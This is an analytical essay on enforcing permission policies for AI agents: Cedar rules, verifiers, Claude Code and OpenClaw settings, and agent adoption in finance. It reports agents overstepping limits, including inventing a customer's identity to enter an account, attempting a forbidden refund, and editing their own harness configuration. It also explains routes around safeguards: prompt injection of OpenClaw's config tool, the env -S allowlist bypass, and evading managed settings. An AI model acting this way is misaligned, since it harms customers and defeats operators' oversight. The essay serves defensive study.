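Most firms write their policies in ordinary prose, which somebody has to translate into rules that software can enforce. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) automates much of that work. The paper's software first builds a schema, a list of the available actions and fields, from the descriptions of the agent's tools. Gemini 3 Pro then drafts Cedar rules from the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and the policy documents. Cedar's tools check the draft for invalid syntax, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and another language model checks whether the rules match the original text. Gemini then redrafts the rules to fix any problems found.

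Mondl and colleagues tested the Cedar rules on MedAgentBench, a set of electronic medical record tasks for agents. The benchmark has no safety policy, so they used an 88-rule policy that Hong and colleagues had written with help from GPT-5.2 for an earlier study. Hong's team had programmed 23 of those rules by hand. Mondl's team replayed recordings of agents at work and counted the runs in which the Cedar rules would have blocked an action.

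With the 23 hand-coded rules already in force, the Cedar rules still blocked something in 167 of 300 ordinary tasks and 42 of 49 adversarial ones. In the other seven adversarial runs, the agent never tried to change a record. The Cedar rules cover more of the policy than the hand-coded ones, but some were not translated from it. Of the 29 prohibitions that blocked anything during the tests, 14 came from Hong's program code, which Claude Opus 4.7 had transcribed into Cedar to make the comparison fair.

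It is less clear that a hospital could work under these rules. Across the three versions of the ordinary tasks, agents tried to change a record in 259 runs, and Cedar blocked 253 of them. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, required the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain the user's confirmation before any change. Because the runs were recordings, the agent couldn't respond to a block by asking for confirmation and trying again, as a live agent could have. Mondl and colleagues say they measured how much of the policy the rules enforce, not how useful the agent remains.

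They do describe the problems they met in field testing, but give no figures. People in high-stakes settings tend to write rules that are too strict, which makes the agent much less useful, and developers then turn the protection off altogether. The model that judges the draft rules is supposed to catch overly strict ones by checking whether each rule is practical as well as correct.

The published rules have weaknesses because they reverse Cedar's usual default, which is to deny any action that no rule permits. A base rule permits every action, and the other rules list exceptions. OpenAI warns that a connector that can only read data today may gain the ability to change it after an update. Under these rules, the agent could use that new ability until someone forbade it. Errors are also more dangerous, because if a prohibition fails to evaluate, the base rule still permits the action. Mondl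 and colleagues say that their software blocks the agent when the policy engine encounters an error, but that solves the problem only if the software also treats a single skipped rule as an error.

Another rule requires certain requests to give "patient care" as their purpose. The agent writes the purpose as part of the tool call, so a misled agent can pass the check by entering those words. Cedar doesn't store earlier requests, so rules about the order of events depend on separate software to follow the conversation and pass Cedar a record of whether the user has confirmed a change. By Anderson's reasoning, that software is part of the security mechanism and has to be as reliable as the rest of it.

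Four of the policy's eight sections have no Cedar rules because they concern matters that can't be checked with a fixed rule, such as how the agent presents itself and how it discusses clinical reasoning.

A translated rule can also be valid but mean the wrong thing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a test in which GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. The output was valid 96.1 per cent of the time but correct only 24.8 per cent. GPT-4o is far behind current models and the language wasn't Cedar, so the error rate today may be much lower. But Cedar's automatic checks test for the same kind of validity, so a firm still needs someone who knows the policy to read the finished rules, though Cedar is fairly easy to read.

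### What blocking does to the task

An agent that can't take a forbidden action may also fail to do the job. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied this with τ-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline and an online shop. The agent has to follow rules such as confirming a customer's identity before changing an order. They ran two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, with and without a verifier. The verifier was a separate call to the same model that could reject an action and send it back for revision.

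The verifier intercepted up to 94 per cent of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both successfully and within the rules. Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential finding in their review, and attribute it to blocked agents looking for other unsafe routes to the same goal.

The data give that explanation little support. Without a verifier, the agents completed between 0 and 2.6 per cent of tasks within the rules. With a verifier that had the full policy, the range was 0 to 4.7 per cent, and the share of tasks completed, whether or not within the rules, hardly changed. The agents almost never worked safely even without a verifier, so the verifier wasn't what stopped them. The most common violation was inventing a customer's details. In the example that Sah and colleagues describe, a customer was reluctant to share personal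 information, so an agent with no verifier searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account.

The study does establish that agents with a planning step and a verifier needed more computing, using 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Dantas and colleagues give the evidence for the verifier tax their lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single study.

The verifier was also weak enforcement. It was a language model, and if it rejected an action three times in one turn, the system ran the last version anyway. This happened in only 28 episodes, so it explains little of the result, but no payment system should work that way. Sah and colleagues instead suggest a fixed software check that rejects any customer or order number that hasn't appeared in an earlier tool result.

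Stricter enforcement had a better effect on task completion in another study in the review, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The study's system, Agent-C, enforces rules about the order of actions. For example, the agent must look up the customer before it can open an order, and that customer must own the order. When the model proposes a tool call, a logic solver checks whether the call would break a rule, given the calls already made. If it would, the model has to produce a different call, and no call runs until one complies.

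The table gives results for the 115 shop tasks in τ-bench. DynaGuard uses a language model to judge each call, while AgentSpec applies fixed rules. In these tests, both simply rejected calls that failed the check.

| Model | Control | Kept to the rules | Completed the task within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 38% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84% | 37% |
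| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | None | 92% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 74% |

Agent-C's perfect score for keeping to the rules is expected, because it is designed to let through only calls that comply. The task completion figures in the last column are more informative. Using a language model to reject calls cut the number of tasks Qwen completed by more than half. Using fixed rules to reject them raised the number, and Agent-C raised it further by steering the model towards a compliant call. On the airline tasks, however, Qwen3-32B completed 39 per cent with AgentSpec and 36 per cent with Agent-C.

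Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 attacks for each setting, in which a customer wanted something the policy forbade. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful goal in 5 of the 17 shop attacks. In a separate example, a customer asked for a refund to a PayPal account instead of the card used for the purchase. Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, although its instructions prohibited doing so. Agent-C compared the account with the payment record and blocked the refund. The agent then passed the case to a person.

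When a firm writes its own rules, each refusal should state which condition the agent has failed to meet. If the message is only "denied" rather than "Confirm the customer's identity first", the agent may have to guess what to do next. Agent-C runs alongside the model, so it can't stop an agent that reaches the order database by another route. The database would need its own check to block that access.

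### Permitted but not authorised

OpenAI's guide separates enforced controls from advisory checks. An enforced control blocks a payment above a threshold or a transfer to an unapproved destination. An advisory check, such as a model that reviews the agent's plans, can flag something doubtful and recommend asking a person. The guide says advisory checks should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. By that standard, the verifier in Sah's study was advisory, even though it could reject actions.

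A different limitation of enforced controls is that they can let an agent commit the company to a contract that nobody there decided to enter into. OpenAI illustrates this with an agent that processes invoices. The agent needs a document-signing service for its work and finds that the company's subscription is about to lapse, so it tries to renew it. If the supplier is approved and the price is within the limit, the two Cedar rules above would allow the payment, even though no component had malfunctioned and no rule had been broken.

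An employee would probably recognise that a renewal is a new commitment and ask a manager. Conventional software would stop because its developers hadn't defined a case for renewals. The agent is flexible enough to work out that a renewal would help, and its credential lets it pay.

A more specific rule would catch this case. The payment system could require the number of an invoice someone in accounts has already approved, and check that number against its own records. The task credential could also list the twelve invoices the clerk wanted paid, so the policy engine enforces the clerk's request instead of a general permission to pay suppliers. OpenAI recommends limiting authority to the task in this way and requiring separate approval for any new commitment.

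Someone still has to realise in advance that paying a debt differs from taking on a new one, and record the difference in a form the engine can check. The engine can enforce its rules perfectly and still permit the wrong act, because it has no information about the firm's intentions beyond those rules. An advisory check may help with cases nobody foresaw. For example, a reviewing model might detect that a renewal isn't an invoice, and a person could then decide before any money moved.

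Separate permissions can also combine to allow something nobody approved. For example, an agent with permission to read customer files and send email can disclose a customer's file. OpenAI suggests testing such combinations and asking what the most serious outcome is that the agent can cause before an independent person or system must make another decision. With a credential for twelve listed invoices, the agent can pay bills that staff have already approved, and perhaps pay them twice if the payment system doesn't reject duplicates. With only the two Cedar rules, it can send up to 5,000 dollars to any approved supplier any number of times.

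## Who can loosen a control

Someone at the firm set the 5,000-dollar limit in those Cedar rules, and it can be raised. Usually only a few people can change a limit in a payment system, but more parties can change the settings in an agent's harness. The employee using the agent can change many of them, the firm's administrators can change more, the vendor can change the default values in an update, and some agents can edit their own configuration.

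### Where products start and how they drift

Wang and colleagues sorted the products in their survey by what an agent may do before anyone has changed a setting.

| Default | What the agent may do at the start | Examples, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Everything | Aider, a coding agent with no sandbox |
| Partial | Common actions, with a prompt for riskier ones | Claude Code, Cursor |
| Closed | Only what a narrow preset or the user allows | Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub's Copilot CLI |
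| Tiered | Different amounts in different layers of the product | OpenClaw, Amazon Bedrock |

The categories are rough. Codex counts as closed, although its usual preset lets the agent edit files and run commands in the project folder. Wang and colleagues also classify Cursor's Auto-Run and Copilot CLI's "YOLO" mode, which skip approvals, as open, so the same product can appear in two categories. They trace every public incident they collected, including the Replit deletion, to an open default, but they don't give the number of incidents or adjust for how many people use each product.

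Wang and colleagues found that products most often let the user widen the agent's permissions during a session but not narrow them. When a prompt offers "always allow", one click removes that prompt from then on, and the user gets no later reminder to reconsider. No product in the survey showed users how far the permissions had widened in a session. Wang and colleagues conclude that even products with closed defaults become more permissive as approvals build up. Users of some products, such as Claude Code, can reverse this by editing their settings, but Wang and colleagues say that people rarely do. They worked from public documents and did not observe users, so they explain how permissions widen but do not measure it.

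### Users

Anthropic found that in June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43 per cent allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter runs whatever code it receives.

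The 5 and 43 per cent are most naturally read as shares of all active users, which would mean that almost everyone who had written a rule had opened the shell completely. If they are shares of the people with rules, about 24 per cent of all users had still done so. The share of users with a hand-written rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Anthropic also found that 62 per cent of users had at some point either used bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts and safety checks, or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. These choices carry very different risks, since a user who stops Claude Code from asking about one test command gives up little protection. The 25 per cent of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode are more worrying. Anthropic's *Permission modes* recommends the mode only for isolated environments, such as a container without internet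 access. Some of these sessions may have run in one, but the published data don't separate them. Anthropic released the numbers to justify a new default, so it had a reason to choose ones that make manual approval look bad. Still, counting settings takes less judgement than grading how harmful an agent's actions were.

The first time someone starts an interactive session with bypass mode enabled, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for what the agent does without permission checks. Claude Code saves the answer and skips the dialog in later sessions. Deny rules still apply in bypass mode, and by default the user still gets a prompt if Claude Code recognises a command that would delete something critical, such as the user's home folder. Since version 2.1.311, users have been able to remove that prompt too, with the setting CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS.

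Auto mode undoes some of this drift, but only while it is on. It ignores broad allow rules but leaves them in the settings file, and Claude Code restores them when the user changes mode. Someone who switches from auto mode to Manual as a precaution for a delicate task may instead reactivate an old rule that allows Python commands, which will then run with neither a classifier nor a prompt.

A limit can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. If a user tells Claude "don't push", meaning not to publish its changes, the classifier treats the message as a reason to block such commands. The classifier rereads the conversation before each decision, so the limit may be lost if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message. Anthropic advises users who need a hard guarantee to write a deny rule.

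### Administrators

A firm can take many of these choices away from its employees. Anthropic's *Managed settings* says that an administrator's settings override those in the user's own files, with a few exceptions where a stricter user setting still applies. One administrator setting makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules employees have written, which would cancel the hand-made rules in Anthropic's June data.

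If an administrator sets the default mode to Manual, sessions start there, but an employee can still choose another mode when starting Claude Code or switch with a keyboard shortcut. To keep employees out of auto mode, the administrator has to disable it, and a separate setting disables bypass mode. Administrators can use these settings to loosen or standardise controls across a firm. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all its employees. Administrators can also override the classifier's default rules about what to block and allow.

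Some protections need a second setting before they are reliable. Turning on Claude Code's sandbox, for example, still leaves two ways for commands to run outside it. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a required program is missing, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands without it, though an administrator can make it stop instead. By default, the agent can also retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and a user's allow rule can approve the retry without a prompt. A strict mode prevents this.

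Managed settings also depend on the computer that applies them. A firm can enter its policy in an online console, and each copy of Claude Code fetches it from Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* calls this arrangement "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a computer that the firm doesn't manage, an employee can get around the policy without administrator rights. For example, Claude Code doesn't fetch the policy if the employee has set it to use a different server address or cloud provider.

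A failed connection can have the same effect. If a computer has never received the policy and cannot fetch it, Claude Code by default warns the user and runs without it. Even when the fetch works, a session may open shortly before the policy arrives. Administrators can require a fresh copy before every start, but then nobody can start Claude Code while Anthropic's server is unreachable.

For firms that manage their employees' computers, Anthropic recommends a stronger arrangement, in which the firm installs the policy on each machine in a place that the operating system protects from the user. This also protects the policy from an agent running under the user's account. The online version gives less protection against such an agent, because Claude Code keeps a copy of the policy in the user's own folder. Neither version affects a different agent that the employee installs.

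A firm that uses both methods can switch off its own rules by accident. Suppose the security team installs a file of deny rules on every laptop, and another team later uses the online console to show Claude Code users a company announcement. By default, Claude Code takes its policy only from the highest-ranked source that contains any setting, and the console outranks the file, so the deny rules stop applying. A few settings, such as the lock on approved network domains, still apply wherever an administrator has put them. Claude Code doesn't warn anyone about the ignored file, although its status command lists it. Anthropic offers an option that merges the sources, but administrators have to turn it on.

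Some sessions never receive the policy. An automated job may sign in with a key from Anthropic's developer console, which belongs to a separate organisation with its own settings. Cowork doesn't use the Claude Code policy in the online console and reads the one on the employee's computer instead. But if the firm requires Cowork to run entirely inside a virtual machine, that policy isn't present there. A firm that chooses this stronger isolation shouldn't assume that its deny rules still apply, and should test a forbidden command in each product it uses.

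### Vendors

Anthropic introduced auto mode in late March 2026 as a research preview that users had to select. Customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms could opt in from early June, according to Anthropic (2026). On 7 August the company announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Anthropic kept the mode optional for Enterprise, API and cloud-platform customers to give administrators time to review the change. It planned to make auto mode the default for these customers within about a month.

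On 22 October, Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, and that it would email Enterprise administrators before their organisations switched. The Enterprise exception in Claude Code had ended by late November. From version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan and cloud platform, unless someone has set another mode. In organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, sessions start in Manual mode instead, but employees can still switch to auto or bypass mode.

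Whether the new default loosened a control depends on what it replaced. It removed a check for users who had read every prompt carefully, but would add one for those who had been running in bypass mode, despite auto mode's error rates. However, Anthropic left existing choices in place and asked users who had set their own default at most once whether they wanted to switch. People who had made bypass mode their default, and so had the least protection, kept it unless they agreed to change.

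For a regulated firm, the timing of a change in defaults matters as well as its merits. An Enterprise customer that reviewed Claude Code in July and set no default would have assessed a product that asks employees before most actions. By late November, the current version used a classifier instead. The firm could have prevented this by setting the starting mode itself, even if it agreed with the vendor's choice at the time, because a new vendor default doesn't change a setting that an administrator has fixed.

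Vendor updates can tighten controls too. Before version 2.1.302, some unattended runs of Claude Code could start in auto mode if they didn't download Anthropic's feature flags, the remote switches that control parts of the product. This could happen when a firm used another company's cloud platform or had turned off usage reporting. A firm that disabled reporting for privacy might unknowingly have left approvals to the classifier. These runs now start in Manual mode unless someone sets a different mode, and Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval and hasn't received it some other way.

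Claude Code supports mods, add-on programs that can make their own tool calls. According to Anthropic's release notes, those calls no longer produce a prompt, even when the user has an ask rule for them. Deny rules and the organisation's policy still apply. A firm that uses an ask rule to have a person approve every payment should check whether a mod could make one.

### The agent itself

Claude can write mods, and according to the same release notes, the mods it writes now turn on without asking in auto and bypass modes. In effect, the agent can add code to its own harness. Claude Code lists the folder for these mods as a protected path, along with its own settings files and the stored copy of the organisation's policy. In auto mode, any attempt to write to these paths normally goes to the classifier, even if the user has a rule that would allow it. In bypass mode, Anthropic lets such writes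 run immediately, so in the quarter of sessions that started in that mode in June, an agent could have rewritten the user's settings for later sessions.

Coding agents may also have access to the controls on other agents. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reported that OpenAI's internal coding agents can inspect the documentation and code behind safeguards. OpenAI's monitoring system reviewed the agents' sessions after they ended, so it could detect tampering but not prevent it.

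OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines and can reach through chat apps, had a flaw of this kind. Its central program, the Gateway, holds the passwords, the configuration and the connections to chat services. The agent has a tool for changing the Gateway's settings, and a guard was supposed to stop the agent from changing sensitive ones. The guard blocked only the settings on a list that the developers maintained by hand. The list became outdated as they added new settings, and the agent could change any setting missing from it.

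*OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) reports that an agent under prompt injection could have changed how commands run, where network traffic and passwords go, or the policies that the operator had set for it. The changes could survive a restart, so an attacker would have needed to mislead the agent only once.

OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.4.23 by reversing the rule. The agent may now change a few named settings, mostly for prompts and models, and the guard rejects all other changes. This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. The advisory rates the flaw as high severity, even though only the owner's agent can use the tool, because OpenClaw does not treat the model as a trusted party.

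### OpenClaw's trusted operator

OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes the default product as a personal assistant for one trusted operator. Sandboxing is off by default, and the agent's shell commands run without prompts on the machine that hosts the Gateway. Wang and colleagues had classed the default as tiered, with some layers closed and others open, but it is open according to OpenClaw's current description.

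The April fix closed only one route to the configuration, the Gateway tool. In a default installation, the agent can also run shell commands on the same machine, so a misled agent might be able to edit the configuration files directly. Although OpenClaw's security model defines the AI model as untrusted, the default settings give it much of the operator's power.

An operator who turns the sandbox on gets considerably more protection. With the default profile for Docker, a common program for running containers, the sandbox has no network access, and commands inside it can't change its core system files. While the sandbox is active, OpenClaw rejects an agent's request to run an individual command on the host. According to OpenClaw, the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary", but it materially limits the damage when the model makes a mistake.

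For commands that run on the host, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* sets out five modes:

| Mode | What happens to a command |
|---|---|
| Deny | OpenClaw blocks it |
| Allowlist | It runs only if it matches a list of approved commands |
| Ask | It runs if it matches the list, and otherwise a person decides |
| Auto | It runs if it matches the list, and otherwise an automatic reviewer considers it before a person does |
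| Full | It runs without a prompt |

OpenClaw stores the policy in two places, its main configuration and a file on the machine that runs the commands, and applies the stricter version. Commands therefore run without prompts only if both versions allow it. This makes accidental loosening less likely than in Claude Code, where one "always allow" click can be enough, but it helps only after an operator has tightened at least one version.

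OpenClaw treats everyone who can sign in to a Gateway as a trusted operator, and states that approvals reduce the risk of accidents but are not an authorisation boundary for each user. If a broker's trading desk and its compliance team shared a Gateway, the approvals wouldn't protect either from the other, so they would probably need separate installations.

OpenClaw can also run Claude Code as a component, in which case OpenClaw's policy replaces Claude Code's permission mode. If OpenClaw is set to run commands without prompts, it starts live Claude sessions in bypass mode, even if the operator has set a different mode for Claude. If its policy is restrictive, it starts them in Manual mode. The program that launches Claude Code can therefore override settings that a firm has approved.

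The trusted-operator model affects how seriously OpenClaw's developers rate a flaw. In allowlist mode, an operator might approve `env`, a Unix program that starts other programs. One of its options lets `env` start a shell and run any command the agent chooses, but OpenClaw's check treated the request as a harmless use of `env`. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw has allowlist exec-guard bypass via env -S* (2026) rates this medium severity because it bypassed a guardrail and was "not an authentication boundary break". The reasoning is that operators are already trusted, so one who gets around the list gains nothing.

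That is sound for operators but less so for the agent. According to the same advisory, the flaw could lead to unintended commands when untrusted content influences the agent's requests. In that case the model is crossing the security boundary, and the later advisory on configuration changes treats the model as untrusted. A firm whose agent reads email from strangers should probably treat a flaw like the one in `env` as more serious than its published rating.

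The developers fixed it anyway in version 2026.2.23 and published the advisory. Under Microsoft's servicing criteria, by contrast, the fix for a bypass of a feature that isn't a security boundary normally waits for a later version of Windows. So a customer can't infer from the word "guardrail" alone that known flaws will go unfixed, and the vendor's record of repairs is better evidence.

### Whether labels inform customers or shift responsibility

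Cursor describes its run modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". It presents its protections as defaults and recommends keeping them on, but one of them, workspace trust, is off by default. When workspace trust is on, Cursor asks whether to open each new project in a restricted mode, which breaks the AI features. For untrusted code, Cursor recommends using a basic text editor instead.

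Labels like these can help a customer decide what else to install. A bank that knows Cursor's run modes are not a boundary can put the agent in a container or give it a login with fewer permissions. Anthropic warns about server-managed settings and offers a stronger alternative, and OpenClaw tells companies they must configure the product before using it. OpenClaw provides one command that shows the restrictions in force and another that detects drift, with fixed codes that a firm can connect to its alarms. If the vendors called the same features boundaries, customers would be more likely to rely on them for protection they can't give.

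The argument that labels shift responsibility to users starts with the vendor's choice of default. Anthropic explicitly asks users to accept responsibility in its dialog for bypass mode, and its own data show that the mode became common. People who approve 97 per cent of permission prompts are unlikely to give this one much thought. Many users also couldn't act on a warning if they read it. Wang and colleagues found that the more reliable kinds of enforcement require a developer or an administrator. Ordinary users get written instructions by default, which are the weakest protection, and have no easy way to move to a stronger one. Cursor's restricted mode has a similar problem, because customers who follow the advice to use it have to give up the product.

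Each account is right about a different group of customers. A firm with security staff can use an accurate label to decide how to configure the product, so the label is useful even when it is unflattering. For someone working alone, or a small business with no administrator, the same label mostly records who will bear the loss. The default settings matter more to these customers than the wording. Codex normally runs with its sandbox on, so a customer who never reads OpenAI's documentation still has one. Customers of Claude Code and OpenClaw have to learn that a sandbox exists and then turn it on.

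## What changes as agents spread to more firms and less technical staff

How much harm a weak default can do depends partly on how many firms run agents and who uses them. The most useful figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms behave. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 105 firms answered the detailed questions, and 80 per cent of them had deployed agents. That figure includes agents that only advise a person. Firms could report more than one kind:

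| What the agent may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% |

At least 46 per cent of these firms, about 48, therefore had agents that act, but only about two had given an agent broad autonomy. Office productivity and coding agents were the most common types. No more than 9 per cent of firms used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to within a year. Another 91 firms answered only part of the survey. The regulators caution that the results describe the participants rather than the whole sector.

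The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) uses a stricter definition, counting only autonomous systems that carry out multi-step workflows without continuous human intervention. Of 352 financial firms worldwide, 52 per cent were adopting such systems, including 29 per cent that were still piloting them and 23 per cent that had gone further. The answers date from October 2025 to January 2026, so the share has probably risen since. Firms chose whether to take part, and those most interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

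Other surveys are harder to use. The EU's insurance regulator, EIOPA, surveyed 347 insurers and found that 65 per cent had adopted generative AI, mostly as proofs of concept, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), but generative AI includes tools that only summarise documents. Consultancies' figures for agents vary with the question asked. Computer Weekly reported Capgemini's finding that 10 per cent of banks and insurers deployed agents at scale, while Deloitte's *State of AI financial services* put "at least moderate" adoption at 21 per cent. In a survey by Camunda, which sells automation software, 69 per cent of organisations said they used agents, but only 11 per cent of agentic use cases had recently reached production, according to Insurance Post's *Agentic AI vision fails to match reality for two-thirds of insurance firms*.

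The Cambridge survey also covered 130 central banks and financial regulators. About half were piloting or using some kind of AI, though not necessarily agents. These percentages are weak evidence about hospitals or other public bodies.

### More actions, more misses

These surveys count firms, so a bank with one agent counts the same as a bank with thousands. The number of dangerous actions that get past a check depends on how much the agents do:

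expected misses = actions × share that are dangerous × miss rate

Assume a bank runs 2,000 agents that each take 200 actions a day, and one action in 10,000 is dangerous. The agents would take 400,000 actions a day, 40 of them dangerous. The miss rates below come from Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, which used only clearly dangerous commands.

| Who checks each action | Miss rate | Missed per day | Missed in 250 working days |
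|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's classifier | 11% | 4.4 | 1,100 |
| A person | 86.4% | About 35 | About 8,600 |

The figure for human reviewers may be optimistic here. Testers caught only about 5 per cent of dangerous commands after 50 or more approval prompts, and an employee approving every action of one agent would see 200 prompts a day. At a 5 per cent catch rate, 38 of the 40 dangerous commands would get through.

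The share of actions that are dangerous is the least certain input. If it were one in a million, the classifier would miss about 11 dangerous actions a year instead of 1,100. A firm could estimate the share by having someone who knows the work review a sample of its logs, though the sample would need to be large to find such rare events.

A pilot can easily give false comfort. With 20 agents and the original assumptions, the classifier would miss an average of 0.88 dangerous actions over 20 working days. If misses are independent, there is about a 41 per cent chance that the pilot has no misses. With the same settings, the classifier would miss four or five dangerous actions a day across 2,000 agents.

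Better classifiers help, but the miss rate would have to fall from 11 per cent to 0.01 per cent for the full deployment to have only one miss a year. The bank can also limit the damage from each miss by narrowing the agents' permissions.

False alarms also grow with volume. At the 0.4 per cent rate from Anthropic's March test, auto mode would wrongly block about 1,600 safe actions a day at this bank. Many agents would find another way to finish the task, but some employees would have to step in, which would give them a reason to want the check turned off.

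### Approvals from people who can't judge the command

Anthropic gives the example of a one-line command that deletes every file ending in ".tmp" in a folder and its subfolders. To judge whether the command is safe, the user has to know which folder the agent is working in and whether any program still needs those files. A developer could find out, but an accounts clerk probably couldn't. Anthropic gave Cowork an always-on limit for this reason.

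Even professional testers approved most dangerous commands when asked for permission, so less technical staff can't do much worse. The bigger loss may be in monitoring the agent as it works. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. They had stopped checking each step and were watching for the agent to go off course. Many office workers won't have the technical knowledge to notice when it does.

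Office workers have their own expertise. A claims handler may judge a refund much better than a developer would, if the approval request shows the customer, the amount and the reason rather than a line of code. In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, recommends something similar for agents that handle email and also read the web. He would let such an agent write drafts but not send messages outside the company without human review. The employee then checks an email, which needs no technical skill. If the agent produces 200 drafts a day, though, approval fatigue will probably return.

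Training could help, but many staff haven't had any. FF News' *New Smarsh UK Survey Shows AI Adoption Surges in Financial Services* reports that 55 per cent of the 2,000 UK finance and insurance employees surveyed had never received official training in using AI tools. Smarsh sells communications data services to firms in these industries, so it has an interest in the result.

*The Mills Review*, published by the FCA, predicts that consumers will soon have agents acting for them too, and CIO Dive quotes its prediction that some firms may let customers' agents connect directly to their systems. A bank can't choose the permission mode of a customer's agent or train the customer to supervise it, so it can only control what its own systems accept.

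### One default in many firms

Suppose each of 100 firms has a 1 per cent chance a year of a serious failure in the check on its agents. If the failures are independent, there is an average of one a year, and the chance of ten or more in the same year is less than one in a million. Now suppose all 100 firms use the same product with the same default settings, and any fault affects all of them. The average is still one failure a year, but all 100 firms have their failures together, in one year out of 100 on average. Each firm faces the same risk in both cases, but in the second its regulator has to deal with 100 failures at once, and customers who want to move to another firm would find the other 99 affected too.

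Many firms share the same AI suppliers. In the Cambridge survey, 76 per cent of financial firms used OpenAI's models and 57 per cent used Google's. In the UK survey, outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35 per cent two years earlier. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Financial Times article, reports that only 24 per cent of firms said they understood outside systems in depth, while 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' safety assurances. If a widely used supplier's assurance is wrong, many firms will have relied on it.

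Two banks with the same supplier can run the same model with very different permissions. Configurations are most alike among firms that never change the default settings. An attacker can buy the same product, practise against its standard configuration, and then use whatever works to attack all of those firms.

A new model can also change what an agent does, even when every setting stays the same. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that helps with security incidents. It could read production logs, post in Slack, and draft an incident document. In November 2025, Anthropic moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, before any human had joined, the agent found the cause and asked a coding agent to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production.

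Anthropic's agent had gained a way to change code through a chat channel, although nobody had given it permission to write code. Code review still limited what it could change. If many firms upgrade to the same model in the same month, their agents could all find new ways around their permissions at about the same time, and not every firm will review the resulting changes.

One advantage of shared products is that a vendor can fix a flaw for every customer at once. A good default also protects small firms that couldn't have built the control themselves. A firm would usually do better to use the shared product and add a limit that doesn't depend on it, such as a cap in its own payment system, than to build its own sandbox to be different from other firms.

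Such limits do little about a different kind of correlation, in which every agent works as designed. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that autonomous AI could amplify market volatility, and considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). If a hundred agents sell the same bond within minutes, each sale may still be within its firm's limits. 凤凰网 also describes a simulation by researchers at Wharton, a US business school, in which trading programs that never communicated could drift into manipulating prices by responding to one another's moves. Few firms let agents trade now, so these warnings are mostly about the future.

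### Harm that nobody can reverse

A developer can usually undo a coding agent's bad edit by restoring the earlier version, but nobody can recall a patient's diagnosis once an agent has emailed it to a stranger. A bank or hospital may also have a legal duty to report the leak, even if the stranger deletes the message. The 4.4 misses a day in the earlier example could therefore all be deleted files that someone restores from a backup, or they could include a leak that leads to an investigation.

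Firms are moving towards using agents for this second kind of work. In the UK survey, 16 per cent of firms used them for automated communications with customers, and 34 per cent either did so or planned to.

Late detection does more harm when agents act quickly. Clinton cites a 2026 report by the Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, which found that companies took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider. An agent taking 200 actions a day would take 13,400 in that time. Many firms may not be checking for incidents at all. Although 94 per cent of the UK firms had a company-wide AI policy or set of standards, only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share tested for leaks.

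A firm that has to report a leak also needs records of what the agent sent. Clinton acknowledged in July 2026 that Anthropic's formal audit logs did not include Cowork's activity. To get a record of each tool call, administrators had to set up Cowork to send one to the firm's own monitoring system. A firm that discovered the gap only after an incident might be unable to tell its regulator which records had leaked.

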